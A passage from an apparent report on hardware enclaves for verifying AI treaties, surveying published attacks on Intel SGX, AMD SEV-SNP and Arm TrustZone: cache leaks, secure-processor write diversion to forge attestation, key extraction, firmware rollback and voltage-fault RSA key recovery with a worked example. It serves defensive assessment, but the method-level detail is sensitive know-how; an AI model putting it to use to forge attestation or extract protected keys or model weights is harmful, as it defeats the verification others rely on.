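The researchers recovered AES and RSA keys from enclaves, along with the sealing key that protects SGX's attestation key. The attack requires administrator rights, which a prover has on its own machines. Intel fixed the flaw with updates to its microcode and its software for building enclaves. A similar flaw could expose data that enclaves leave in shared buffers, even on a future processor without speculative execution.

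### AMD's way predictor

Schwarz and colleagues saw ZombieLoad's leakage only on Intel processors. In November 2026, *SKYFALL* demonstrated a data-sampling attack on AMD chips that could read data from confidential virtual machines. The attack used a part of AMD's L1 cache that researchers had targeted for years.

The data at each address can be stored in one of several places in the cache, called ways. Checking all of them uses power, so AMD's processors compute a short hash of the address to predict the right one. When two addresses have the same hash, the prediction can be wrong until the processor checks the full address. Lipp, Hadžić and colleagues had already reverse-engineered the predictor in AMD designs from 2011 to 2019. They used these collisions to observe which memory a victim accessed, but not to read its contents.

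Transient scheduler attacks, disclosed in 2025, exploit a group of flaws in AMD processors. In one, a wrong prediction lets later instructions start working on a value from the wrong place in the cache. The processor corrects the mistake, but the time those instructions take can reveal something about the value. AMD issued microcode and software fixes that clear the leftover data at certain points.

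The earlier attacks used hashes of virtual addresses, which programs use and the page table translates into physical addresses. *SKYFALL* found that the predictor also hashes physical addresses and addresses internal to the processor. An attacker can choose a virtual address with the same hash as protected data, and the predictor then points to that data in the cache.

The attacker also needs the data to remain in the cache, and AMD's earlier repair had left some gaps. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), a hypervisor can deliberately make a confidential virtual machine fail to start after the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state into the cache. The processor skips its usual clean-up after a failed start, so the hypervisor can then read what is left.

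The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. To get the key, they changed the victim's operating system to pause while the key was in the registers, which made the demonstration easier than a real attack. They say a hypervisor could find the same moment by single-stepping with SEV-Step. The attack can also read some of the virtual machine's memory. If it works on other keys, a prover might be able to steal the one that encrypts traffic between a confidential virtual machine and its GPU. Model weights and test questions would then be exposed on the way to the GPU, even if the GPU had no flaw.

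*SKYFALL* also read decrypted microcode patches and memory reserved for the computer's most privileged firmware. AMD has issued new microcode, and server owners have to get the accompanying firmware update from their server's manufacturer.

### The cost of a complete repair

Processors are fast partly because programs share these structures and the processor does not wait for every check, so vendors have a reason to clear a buffer at particular moments instead of removing the sharing altogether. Even the limited repairs could reduce performance sharply. The Linux news site Phoronix found that after the CrossTalk repair, the main random-number instruction ran at about 3% of its original speed in some tests. Intel said that its repair for Downfall could slow some workloads by up to 50%. Apple measured performance losses of up to 40% on Macs with full protection against RIDL and ZombieLoad,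 which includes turning off hyperthreading. Test versions of the software repair for LVI made enclave programs 2 to 19 times slower.

A verifier might accept a 19-fold slowdown that most cloud customers would not, at least for a small evaluation program. The GPU does most of the computation when an AI model runs, so a much slower program on the central processor could be tolerable. A treaty could also require hyperthreading to be off, which a verifier can check through Intel's attestation for SGX. Reserving whole processors for enclaves would help against attacks from neighbouring programs, but it would not stop *SKYFALL*, because its attacker is the hypervisor that starts the enclave.

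A verifier will find it harder to judge whether a repair closes every route to the data. Attestation can show that a machine has the latest microcode, but not that the microcode closes routes nobody has published. Even the people who found these flaws often did not fully understand them. Schwarz and colleagues relied on patents and sparse documentation to explain ZombieLoad, and could neither prove nor disprove their hypothesis. Van Bulck and colleagues could only guess at the exact hardware flaw behind Foreshadow. The decrypted microcode from *SKYFALL* might make it easier to look for gaps in AMD's repairs, both for a verifier's experts and for a prover with its own AMD servers.

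## Breaks of AMD's confidential virtual machines

Most published software attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines exploit control that the hypervisor or the start-up firmware still has over the chip. AMD launched the technology in 2017 and has rebuilt it several times since, each time removing something the hypervisor could misuse. *SKYFALL* works differently, by recovering data that an AMD processor accidentally leaves in its cache.

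### From SEV to ciphertext hiding

AMD's first version, SEV, encrypted a virtual machine's memory but not its registers, the small stores in a processor core that hold the values a program is working on. Whenever the processor paused a virtual machine, it saved the registers to memory as plaintext. Felicitas Hetzelt and Robert Buhren described in 2017 how a hypervisor could exploit this. The second version, SEV-ES, encrypts the saved registers and checks them for changes before the virtual machine resumes.

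SEV-ES still let the hypervisor rearrange memory. In 2018, Mathias Morbitzer and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC used this in an attack called SEVered against a virtual machine running a web server. The hypervisor worked out which page of memory held a public file, then edited its own layer of page tables so that the file's address led to a different page of the same virtual machine. When the attacker requested the file over the network, the processor decrypted the other page and the server sent out its contents. By repeating this, the attacker could extract the virtual machine's entire memory without breaking the encryption.

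The encryption was also unauthenticated, so the processor decrypted memory without checking whether anyone had changed it. An altered block usually decrypted to random bytes. But AMD varied the encryption by address in a predictable way, and in 2020 Luca Wilke and colleagues' SEVurity attack showed that a hypervisor could copy encrypted blocks to new addresses so that they decrypted to instructions of its choice.

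SEV-SNP, the third version, countered both attacks with the reverse map table, the ownership table described earlier. The table records each page's owner and the address the owner uses for it. If the hypervisor points that address at another page, as in SEVered, the processor detects the mismatch. The hypervisor also cannot write to an enclave's pages, so it can no longer move encrypted blocks around, although the encryption itself remained unauthenticated.

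The hypervisor could still read the encrypted pages, and Mengyuan Li and colleagues exploited this in CipherLeaks in 2021. The processor saves a virtual machine's registers at the same address every time, and its encryption is deterministic, so a register that holds one bit of a secret key at a time has only two possible ciphertexts, one for 0 and one for 1. CipherLeaks recovered keys from constant-time code in OpenSSL.

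AMD added randomness to the saved registers, but other researchers found the same leak in ordinary memory. Two attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, used it to infer neural networks' weights and users' inputs. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) misused a function that moves an enclave's pages. Each move re-encrypts the data for a new address, which let the hypervisor compare the victim's ciphertext with that of known data. They obtained cryptographic keys and user passwords this way.

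AMD's newest server chips offer ciphertext hiding, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading an enclave's encrypted memory. It does not stop someone who reads the memory modules directly, and it does little against an attacker who can change the ownership table or get the chip to decrypt the data, as several later attacks did.

### Tampering with the processor cores

CacheWarp, an attack published in 2023 by a team led by the German research centre CISPA, let a hypervisor cancel an enclave's latest writes to memory, so the enclave carried on with older values. When a program writes to memory, the new value often stays in the cache for a while before it reaches the memory modules. An old processor instruction empties the cache without saving such values. The hypervisor could pause the enclave and run this instruction at the right moment.

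Suppose a program stores a zero in memory, then overwrites it with the user's identity number. If the hypervisor cancels the second write, the program reads the zero, which is the administrator's identity number in Linux. The CacheWarp team used such rollbacks to log in without a password, gain administrator rights and recover an RSA key. AMD issued a microcode fix for Zen 3, its first core design to support SEV-SNP. AMD did not fix older chips, because it had never promised that SEV and SEV-ES would protect memory integrity.

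*StackWarp* (2026), also from CISPA, corrupts the stack pointer, a register that marks where a program's current working data and return addresses are. An undocumented setting affects the circuit that AMD's cores use to speed up changes to this register. If the hypervisor switches the setting while an enclave runs on the same core, the enclave's stack pointer is off by an amount the attacker can choose. The enclave may then use the wrong data or return to the wrong part of its program.

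CISPA described the manipulation as deterministic, so it does not depend on luck. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers reconstructed an RSA key, got past password checks and ran their own code in the kernel of the enclave's operating system. OffSeq's *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* lists every generation of AMD's current core family as affected. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes the flaw to inadequate access controls on the setting. The attack needs two programs to share a core. AMD's attestation reports show whether a machine allows this, so a verifier could refuse machines that do.

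Neither attack forges attestation. As with Heckler and WeSee, though, the enclave's reports stay valid while the operator interferes with it.

CVE-2024-56161, a flaw that Google's security researchers disclosed in February 2025, gave attackers control of the microcode. AMD signs its microcode updates so that processors will reject anyone else's. The signature check reduces an update to a short hash, and finding other data with the same hash must be practically impossible. AMD used a hash function that meets this requirement only if its key is secret. Every affected chip contained the same key, which AMD had taken from an example published by the American standards agency NIST. Anyone who knew the key could produce microcode that passed the check.

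The attack required administrator rights on the host. To demonstrate it, Google's researchers made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time. AMD first listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and later added Zen 5. The researchers did not demonstrate forging an attestation report, which a different part of the chip produces. But microcode is in the trusted computing base and helps check page ownership, so an operator who can replace it can probably undo SEV-SNP's protections. AMD's fix also lets attestation show that a machine has received it.

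### The secure processor

AMD does not let the main cores sign attestation reports or set up enclaves. It gives these jobs to the Platform Security Processor, a small Arm processor on the same chip that runs only firmware signed by AMD. The secure processor starts before the main cores. It loads the memory encryption keys, fills in the reverse map table, creates and destroys confidential virtual machines, and signs their attestation reports. The hypervisor can ask it to do some of these things but cannot change its firmware. (An attacker with physical access might be able to run code on it, as AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* acknowledges, and researchers have also done so by disturbing its voltage.)

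The secure processor has little memory of its own, so it keeps the reverse map table in the server's main memory, along with a guest context page for each enclave. This page contains the enclave's measurement and a bit that sets whether the operator may debug the enclave. If the bit is on, the secure processor will decrypt or write to any part of the enclave's memory for the hypervisor. Attestation reports show the bit, so a customer or verifier can refuse an enclave that starts with debugging on.

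An attacker therefore only needs to change what the secure processor stores in main memory, without taking over the processor itself. The reverse map table normally prevents such changes, and it also contains entries that forbid writing to the table itself. However, this protection only starts once the secure processor has filled in the table.

*RMPocalypse* (2025) exploited that gap. Other hardware was supposed to keep the main cores away from the table while the secure processor filled it in, but this barrier was incomplete, so a hypervisor could alter part of the table before the table's own protection began. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, used this to turn on debugging in a running enclave, restore old register contents, inject code and fake attestation. They tested the attack on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, then every generation with SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek reported that AMD sent fixes to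 server manufacturers.

### Sending the secure processor's writes astray

AMD builds its server chips from several pieces of silicon joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric. The secure processor's requests to read or write main memory cross this network. In 2026, the ETH Zurich group published four "interconnect corruption attacks" (XCA) that interfere with these requests.

The first, Fabricked, was made public in April. The same set of addresses covers both memory and devices such as network cards, so the fabric needs rules about where to send each request. The secure processor sets and locks the rules for memory. The start-up firmware, or BIOS, sets the rules for devices, because only the motherboard's maker knows which devices are on the board. The BIOS is then supposed to have the secure processor lock the device rules too.

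Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, modified the BIOS of a server board to leave out that request, and the server still started with SEV-SNP available. They also found that the fabric checked the secure processor's requests against the device rules first, even when the requests were meant for memory. They wrote a device rule that covered the reverse map table, which sent the secure processor's writes to an address where no device was listening. The fabric discarded the writes without an error. The secure processor reported success, but the table still held whatever the hypervisor had put there.

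Because the attackers controlled the table, they could write to an enclave's guest context page, which the secure processor encrypts but does not check for changes. The attackers overwrote the 16-byte block containing the debug bit with arbitrary data. The block then decrypted to random data, so the bit was 1 about half the time, and they repeated the overwrite until it was. In 1,006 experiments, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and the enclave could not detect the failed attempts.

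Forging attestation was even simpler. The secure processor measures a virtual machine once, when it starts, and copies the stored measurement into later reports. The attackers started an approved virtual machine, saved its encrypted measurement, and used it to overwrite the measurement of a modified one. In every attempt, the secure processor then signed a report that the approved software was running.

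BreakFAST followed in May. It required only control of the hypervisor, not a modified BIOS. The fabric has a second network that carries settings for the chip's components, and the hypervisor is not allowed to change the sensitive ones. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, redirected the secure processor's ordinary memory requests to the circuits that control these settings. The circuits accepted the changes because the secure processor attaches its high privilege even to requests that do not need it. The attackers then turned off the protection that keeps devices out of enclave memory. XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) reports a 100% success rate on Zen 4 and Zen 5, both for forging attestation and for turning on debugging.

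*STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), published in August, describes an attack in which the secure processor's requests reach the right place but it works with outdated data. Normally, when the secure processor accesses memory, the hardware checks whether a core has a newer version of the data in its cache. Schlüter and Shinde found that the hypervisor could turn this check off by changing a setting. They prepared a page in a core's cache and gave the page to the secure processor, which wrote new data to memory. When the core later wrote its cached version back to memory, it overwrote that data.

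Schlüter and Shinde used this to replace an enclave's guest context page with one saved from an earlier virtual machine that had debugging on. They report that this worked every time on Zen 5 and that Zen 4 is also vulnerable. In another test, they cancelled the write that delivers random numbers to a program inside the enclave, so the program got whatever was already in memory. That could make its cryptographic keys predictable. The page they could replace holds the measurement, but they did not demonstrate a forged report.

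Mior, which became public in November, again redirected the writes that set up the reverse map table, this time to a graphics card. According to The Hacker News, the team behind it believes the secure processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return what it had received. The secure processor therefore detected no error, while part of the real table stayed empty. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports that attackers could then read and change enclave memory or forge valid attestation reports.

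The debugging attack in Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. Both that attack and the forgery worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a suitable card. The team tested only one Zen 5 chip but thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable.

| Attack | Public since | Control needed | Result | Forged attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | November 2023 | Hypervisor | RSA key recovered, passwords bypassed | No |
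| CVE-2024-56161 | February 2025 | Host administrator | Attacker's microcode accepted | Not demonstrated |
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | Hypervisor | Debugging turned on, code injected | Yes |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Hypervisor | RSA key recovered, attacker's code run | No |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Hypervisor and BIOS | Debugging on after 1.97 attempts on average; forgery 100% | Yes |
| BreakFAST | May 2026 | Hypervisor | 100% success | Yes |
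| Staleus | August 2026 | Hypervisor | 100% success | Not demonstrated |
| Mior | November 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device | 1,000 of 1,000 attempts | Yes |

In these forgeries, AMD's genuine secure processor signs a false report, so the attacker must use a vulnerable AMD machine to produce each one. In Foreshadow, by contrast, the attackers stole Intel's attestation key and could sign reports without an enclave. The attackers in Fabricked and Mior replaced only the measurement, so a verifier could still use the firmware version in the report to reject machines without the relevant fix. This would not help with reports signed before anyone disclosed the flaw.

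A prover controls the hypervisor and usually the BIOS on its own machines. But some motherboards have a separate chip that accepts only firmware signed by the board's maker. A treaty could require these boards, which would make the Fabricked and Mior attacks harder, but not BreakFAST or Staleus. SEV-SNP does not interact with the chip, so inspectors would have to check the boards directly.

### Why the first fix was not enough

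XCA explains that AMD designed the Infinity Fabric for performance and flexibility. An ordinary server relies on the BIOS and hypervisor to configure the fabric correctly. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile but still leaves much of the configuration to them. The secure processor therefore has to check their settings, and it can miss some or check too early.

AMD had foreseen that an attacker might put the reverse map table at a device's address, so the secure processor built a map of the memory and confirmed that the table was not in a device's range. But it did not confirm that the BIOS had locked the device rules, which allowed the Fabricked attack to change them after the check. Schlüter and colleagues advise AMD to lock the rules first and then rebuild the map. They could not tell whether the unexpected order in which the fabric applies its rules was a hardware bug, or whether fixing it would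 require a new generation of chips.

Each fix also dealt with a particular route of attack. RMPocalypse relied on writes by the main cores, while Fabricked diverted the secure processor's own writes. BreakFAST and Staleus exploited two other components of the fabric. The Mior team says its flaw is separate from Fabricked and unrelated to the fix for it. In February 2026, stack.watch's *AMD SEV Firmware Improper Init Corrupts RMP Memory* (2026) listed another start-up flaw, which did not involve the fabric. The firmware used a variable before giving it a value.

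Testing every setting in advance may be impossible for outsiders. Each main core has a few thousand configuration registers, and researchers can try these one by one, as they did to find the setting behind StackWarp. But on a Zen 5 chip, Schlüter and Shinde found about 8.6 million registers in the fabric's settings network that returned a meaningful value to the hypervisor. A bad access can crash the whole server, and restarting takes about five minutes. If every access caused a crash, testing the 262,144 registers in one of the network's 4,096 ranges would take 2.5 years, and testing each bit separately would take 80 years.

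The 80 years is a worst case for one machine. A state with 1,000 test servers could do the work in about a month, and AMD has internal debugging tools that independent researchers lack. Schlüter and Shinde also found, by hand, four more settings that change where the secure processor's requests go. The secure processor stopped responding when they tried these settings, but they think someone who knew the hardware better might be able to use them for another attack.

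AMD could also make a successful diversion less useful to an attacker. Fabricked, Staleus and Mior all ended with a changed guest context page, which the secure processor accepted because it cannot detect such changes. An integrity check on that page would stop an attacker from flipping the debug bit at random or pasting in another machine's measurement. It would not stop Staleus, which restores a complete and genuine older page. To stop that, the secure processor would also need to check that the page is current, perhaps by keeping a small counter or hash for each enclave in its own memory. BreakFAST would remain a problem, because an attacker who controls the chip's settings may be able to get around such checks.

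AMD declined to fix one reported attack that required physical access to the motherboard, but it has treated the fabric attacks as flaws to repair. The large number of reports in little over a year partly reflects an unusual weakness in AMD's design, since Staleus depends on a separate secure processor that XCA's *Staleus* (2026) says Intel TDX and Arm's newer design do not use. But the ETH Zurich group could study AMD's start-up process because AMD has published much of the relevant source code. The group also considered studying Intel's process and gave up because Intel's checking mechanism is secret and undocumented. Google's reviewers looked for ways that a malicious BIOS could break TDX and found none, but they too complained about missing specifications and source code. Intel's shorter list of start-up flaws is therefore weak evidence that its start-up process is safer.

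## Flaws in Arm TrustZone software

Arm's TrustZone is older than Intel's and AMD's enclaves and depends heavily on software that outsiders cannot inspect. Arm has supplied it on its main processors since 2004, and hundreds of millions of phones and other mobile devices use it, according to *SoK* (Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues, 2020), a survey of its flaws. A treaty about data centres would probably not rely on TrustZone directly, but two of its problems could affect any enclave. Most of its failures came from ordinary programming mistakes, and devices could often still run the old, flawed software after a fix was released.

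### One secure world for everything

TrustZone gives each processor core two modes, a normal world for Android and its apps and a secure world for sensitive work. A single bit records which world the core is in, and the core sends this bit with each request to memory or a device. The hardware blocks normal-world requests for anything reserved for the secure world. To switch worlds, software calls the secure monitor, a small program with the highest privileges on the chip.

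The secure world has its own operating system, which runs programs called trusted applications. On a phone, these check fingerprints and PINs, handle payments, store cryptographic keys and decrypt films. Android cannot read their memory, but it sends them commands.

SGX hardware separates each enclave from the others, but TrustZone hardware separates only the two worlds and relies on the secure operating system to keep trusted applications apart. *ReZone* (2022) points out that this operating system can access memory in both worlds, so an attacker who takes it over can control the whole phone. TrustZone also has no built-in memory encryption and no hardware for sending signed measurements to a remote verifier. Vendors have to implement attestation in secure-world software, where a bug can undermine it.

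### What the bug reports had in common

Cerdeira and colleagues collected 207 bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018. The reports covered secure-world software from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro, along with some flaws that affected several systems. Of these, 124 had entries in a public vulnerability database. Of those 124, 53 (43%) were critical, which usually meant that an attacker could completely compromise the secure or the normal world. Over the same period, 242 of 1,647 Linux flaws (15%) were critical.

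Qualcomm accounted for 52 of the 53 critical flaws, but Cerdeira and colleagues warn that it may simply have reported its bugs more diligently. The count also depends on how much outsiders can inspect. Linaro's system is open source, and 36 of its 40 reports came from examining the code and its change history, which outsiders could not do for the closed systems.

The survey sorted 187 programming errors by cause:

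| Cause | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Input not properly checked, in trusted applications | 62 | 33% |
| Input not properly checked, in the secure operating system's kernel | 52 | 28% |
| Input not properly checked, in the boot loader or secure monitor | 7 | 4% |
| Faulty memory protection | 32 | 17% |
| Errors in cryptography and other security mechanisms | 11 | 6% |
| Programs interfering with each other | 11 | 6% |
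| Devices set up wrongly | 8 | 4% |
| Software side channels | 4 | 2% |

Nearly two-thirds of the errors were failures to check input. For example, if a trusted application does not check the length of a message from Android, the message can overwrite other parts of the application's memory. Qualcomm's kernel had no code to check the memory addresses that trusted applications passed to it, which left all 69 of its system calls vulnerable.

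These systems also lacked defences that were standard in ordinary operating systems, which load programs at random addresses so that attackers cannot predict where they are. Trustonic loaded every trusted application at the same address, and Qualcomm's randomisation allowed only about 500 positions. Beniamini (2017), writing for Google's Project Zero security team, had already found that both companies' systems lagged behind modern operating systems.

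TrustZone has hardware weaknesses too. CLKSCREW extracted keys by manipulating a phone's voltage and clock. *Hardware-Backed Heist* (Ryan, 2019) described stealing a signing key from Qualcomm's secure world through a side channel. Ryan noted that researchers had studied such attacks much less on TrustZone than on SGX, so software bugs may predominate partly because researchers looked for them more.

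### Qualcomm's disk-encryption keys

In 2016, Gal Beniamini extracted keys that protected disk encryption on Android phones with Qualcomm chips. Android encrypted a phone's storage with a random key and locked that key with the owner's PIN or password. Each guess at the PIN or password required a signature from Keymaster, a trusted application that stores keys, so that someone who copied the storage couldn't try every short PIN on a fast computer. The signing key was supposed to stay on the phone, which could limit the number of guesses.

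Beniamini found that Qualcomm's Keymaster derived two keys from the chip's hardware key and some fixed text, and used them to encrypt and authenticate the signing key. It kept both derived keys in its own memory, so anyone with enough control over the secure world could copy them. Apple avoided this problem by using a key built into the chip that no software can read.

Beniamini had already found a bug in Widevine, the trusted application for protected video, that let an attacker run code in the secure world, and a second bug that gave control of the secure operating system's kernel. Hardware still stopped Widevine from reading Keymaster's memory and prevented changes to most of the kernel's code, but one region was unprotected. Beniamini put a small program there and made Keymaster run it in place of a normal system function. The program copied the keys to memory that Android could read.

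Patching those bugs did not make the keys safe. The keys came from a hardware key that never changes, so an attacker could reinstall the old software on a patched phone, exploit the bug and get the same keys. After discussions with Qualcomm, Beniamini reported that a proper fix would not be simple and might require new hardware.

Phone makers sign the secure-world software, so a government could get the keys without exploiting a bug by ordering a phone maker to sign a version that reveals them. A prover with influence over the company that signs an enclave's firmware could do the same.

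### Samsung's reused initialisation vectors

Samsung wrote its own Keymaster and made a different mistake. Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool (2022) showed in *Trust Dies in Darkness* that an attacker who controlled Android could extract keys from Samsung's Keymaster, and estimated that the flaw affected about 100 million phones and tablets.

Keymaster encrypts each key it creates and gives the result to Android to store. Samsung's version used AES-GCM, which produces a stream of random-looking bits from an encryption key and an initialisation vector, a number that must not be reused with the same key. It combines this stream with the data using exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the vector is reused with the same key, the stream repeats, and anyone who has both encrypted messages and knows what one of them says can work out the other.

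Suppose the secret is 1011 and the stream is 0110, so Android stores 1101. The attacker asks Keymaster to encrypt a known value, 0001, with the same stream, and gets 0111. Combining the two encrypted values cancels the stream and leaves 1010. Combining that with 0001 gives 1011, the secret.

On the Galaxy S9, the attacker could force this repetition because Keymaster let Android choose the vector when importing a key, and the encryption key depended only on the chip's hardware key, fixed text and values that Android supplied. The older S8 was safe from this attack because its Keymaster ignored any vector Android sent.

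For the S10, Samsung added a random value to the calculation of each encryption key, which would have stopped the attack. But Keymaster still contained code for an older key format without the random value, and Android could request that format. An attacker could make all new keys use the old format, and they stayed in that format after updates. The S20 and S21 had the same problem, even though they included a separate tamper-resistant security chip.

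The attack also undermined attestation, in which Keymaster certifies to a remote server that it created a key inside secure hardware. Shakevsky and colleagues registered a phone with a test login service using a key in the old format, and Keymaster issued a valid certificate for it. They then extracted the key and used it to log in without going through Keymaster, even though the certificate correctly stated that the key was created in secure hardware.

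Samsung removed Android's option to choose the vector and later removed the old format. To find the flaws, the researchers had to reverse-engineer Samsung's undocumented design from 26 versions of its firmware. They argued that vendors should use open, proven standards instead.

### Old software with a valid signature

Many phones keep trusted applications as files in Android's storage and load them into the secure world when needed. The secure operating system checks each file's signature, but the old version's signature remains valid after a bug is fixed. An attacker who controls Android can therefore load the old version and exploit a bug that the vendor has already fixed. This is called a rollback attack, and it resembles replaying old encrypted memory.

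The usual defence is a version counter. Each application has a version number that its signature covers. The phone records the highest version it has loaded, using storage that Android cannot secretly alter. Once the phone has loaded version 3, it refuses to load version 2. This works only if the vendor raises the number when it fixes a bug.

In *Spill the TeA*, Busch, Mao and Payer examined 35,541 trusted applications from 1,330 firmware images across the five most common phone brands. Using 37 known flaws, they found 2,582 cases in which a phone could still load a vulnerable version of an application, 265 of them on the latest firmware. One flaw could account for many cases because different models share code. Samsung told them that models released after the Galaxy S22 had rollback protection, but that it could not add this to the older phones they had reported.

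Raising a counter can also help attackers. Busch and colleagues found that vendors occasionally raised a counter, and that these changes tended to coincide with severe flaws. An attacker who noticed the change could look for the same flaw in products whose counters had not changed. Vendors could hide this signal by raising the counter with every release.

At a hacker conference in December 2025, researchers demonstrated a complete rollback attack on a Xiaomi Redmi Note 11S. The attack, described in *Not To Be Trusted*, begins with an attacker who already controls Android. MediaTek, which made the phone's chip, had fixed a bug in a trusted application that installs keys, but the phone still accepted the old version. The researchers used the old version to reach a service that could access all the phone's memory, and then took over the secure monitor. They made the phone accept any PIN and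 extracted keys for protected video.

Mao reports in *From S-EL0 to S-EL3, BeanPod TEE Exploitation* that the step from the trusted application to full control came in summer 2024, more than a year before the conference.

A prover could try rollback on its own servers. Attestation would let a verifier reject outdated firmware, but the verifier would also need to know the version of any component the enclave loads later.

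### How a repair reaches a device

Several companies contribute to the secure world of a single phone. Arm designs the processor architecture, and the Trusted Firmware project maintains reference code for the secure monitor. A chipmaker such as Qualcomm or MediaTek builds the chip, writes its first start-up code and usually chooses the secure operating system, which may come from another company such as Trustonic. The phone maker adds trusted applications, some from other suppliers, and sends updates to customers. A chipmaker's fix protects a phone only after the phone maker includes it in an update and the owner installs it.

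Mistakes early in this chain can spread widely. Four of the five systems in the 2020 survey based their secure monitor on Arm's reference code. That code once had a faulty check for numbers too large for the processor to handle, which left any 32-bit monitor that relied on it unprotected. Phone makers' own additions are less widely shared but have had less scrutiny. Check Point Research described its study of Xiaomi's trusted applications as the first security review of them.

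A MediaTek flaw disclosed in March 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility for a vulnerability. Researchers at Ledger, which sells hardware for storing cryptocurrency keys, found the flaw in the code that starts a phone before Android loads. The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds* (2026) reports that they could extract the phone's PIN and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets in about 45 seconds. Ledger blamed both MediaTek's chips and Trustonic's secure operating system. Trustonic replied that the same version of its software did not have the problem on other companies' chips, according to Android Authority's *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones*.

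MediaTek sent phone makers a fix on January 5. Its *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026) lists 35 affected chip models but rates the flaw as medium severity and describes it only as a possible leak of "device unique identifiers". A verifier who relied on that description could easily underestimate the flaw.

Fixes for AI servers similarly pass through several parties, since some of AMD's reach owners through server manufacturers. Under a treaty, the prover would be responsible for installing them, and it might prefer to leave a useful flaw in place. The verifier could set a deadline for each fix and reject attestation reports from machines that miss it, provided the reports cover the repaired component.

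### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

In 2021, Arm announced the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which adds a separate world for confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. The hardware checks a table that records which world each block of memory belongs to. As with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the hypervisor manages these virtual machines but cannot read their memory. The secure operating system cannot read it either, so a bug in a trusted application should no longer expose everything on the chip.

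CCA also provides memory encryption and attestation. It still depends on privileged firmware to manage the realms and the memory table, and a bug in that firmware could undo the separation. Each chipmaker builds its own version, so a verifier would have to assess each one.

Outside researchers have had little chance to test CCA on real hardware. Chips that support it were slow to reach the market, so they did much of their early work on simulators or on older chips that imitated parts of the design. Simulators can help find firmware mistakes, but they would probably miss flaws like those in AMD's Infinity Fabric.

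## Voltage and clock faults caused by the machine's owner

The CLKSCREW attack extracted keys from a phone's secure world by running the processor faster than its voltage allowed, which made it calculate wrongly. It did not depend on a bug in TrustZone software. A server's owner controls its power supply and can try the same thing. Memory encryption does not help, because the error happens inside the chip, before the processor encrypts the result.

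### Why a chip miscalculates

A processor holds intermediate results in small circuits called flip-flops, which take in a new value each time the clock ticks. Between ticks, signals travel through the logic that connects one flip-flop to the next. Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKscrew*, give the condition for a correct result, which in simpler notation is

T ≥ F + P + S + K

T is the time between clock ticks, and P is the time a signal needs to travel the slowest path. F is the time a flip-flop needs to pass on a value, S is the time it needs to accept one, and K is a constant that depends on the design. A faster clock reduces T, and a lower voltage increases P by slowing the signals. At 2 GHz, T is 0.5 nanoseconds. If the right-hand side is normally 0.45 nanoseconds and a voltage drop raises it to 0.55, the signal arrives too late, so the flip-flop keeps its old value and the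 program continues with a wrong bit.

Operations with long signal paths tend to fail first. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues could cause errors in multiplications on Intel processors but not in additions. The errors usually flipped one to five neighbouring bits. The attacker has to find a voltage low enough to cause errors but high enough to keep the computer running, and this range varies with temperature and between chips of the same model. One chip reliably miscalculated after a voltage cut of about 250 millivolts at 47°C, but needed a cut of 270 millivolts at 39°C. Two other chips of the same model crashed after a cut of about 160 millivolts.

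### How one wrong signature reveals a key

RSA signing, as in the earlier page-fault attack, uses a secret power d and a public number N. N is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and anyone who finds them can work out the private key. To sign about four times faster, software often does the calculation once with p and once with q instead of with N, then combines the results. Anyone can check the signature s by raising it to a public power e and dividing by N, which should leave the signed number m as the remainder.

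Suppose a fault spoils the calculation with p but not the one with q. Then s^e − m is still a multiple of q, but no longer a multiple of p. The greatest common divisor of s^e − m and N is therefore q:

q = gcd(s^e − m, N)

A computer can find this divisor almost instantly, even when N is far too large to factor.

In a small example, p = 5, q = 11, N = 55, e = 3, d = 27 and m = 2. The calculation with 5 gives 3, the calculation with 11 gives 7, and the two combine to give the signature 18. This signature is correct because 18³ is 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55, which equals m. If a fault changes the 3 to a 4, the signature becomes 29. Then 29³ − 2 is 24,387, or 11 × 2,217, and the greatest common divisor of 24,387 and 55 is 11. Dividing 55 by 11 gives the other prime, 5.

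Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton published the original version of this attack in 1997. Their version required comparing a correct signature with a faulty one, but a refinement by Arjen Lenstra needs only the faulty signature and m. Software can block the attack with little extra computation by checking each signature before releasing it. Some cryptographic libraries do this by default, but Murdock and colleagues noted that Intel's library for enclaves did not give its signing function the public key needed for the check.

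Similar methods work on AES, where the attacker compares correct and faulty encryptions of the same data. Murdock and colleagues recovered an AES key from an enclave in a couple of minutes, including the time to cause the fault.

### Faults through software controls

A computer's operating system adjusts the processor's speed and voltage to save energy. Tang and colleagues, at Columbia University, found that the controls for this on a Nexus 6 phone had no safety limits. Each core had its own clock, so their program could run safely on one core while it briefly raised the speed of another to 3.69 GHz, above the advertised maximum of 2.65 GHz. They used this to attack an AES program they had placed in TrustZone as a test. They needed about 20 attempts to get a useful fault, then 12 minutes of calculation to reduce the possible keys to 3,650.

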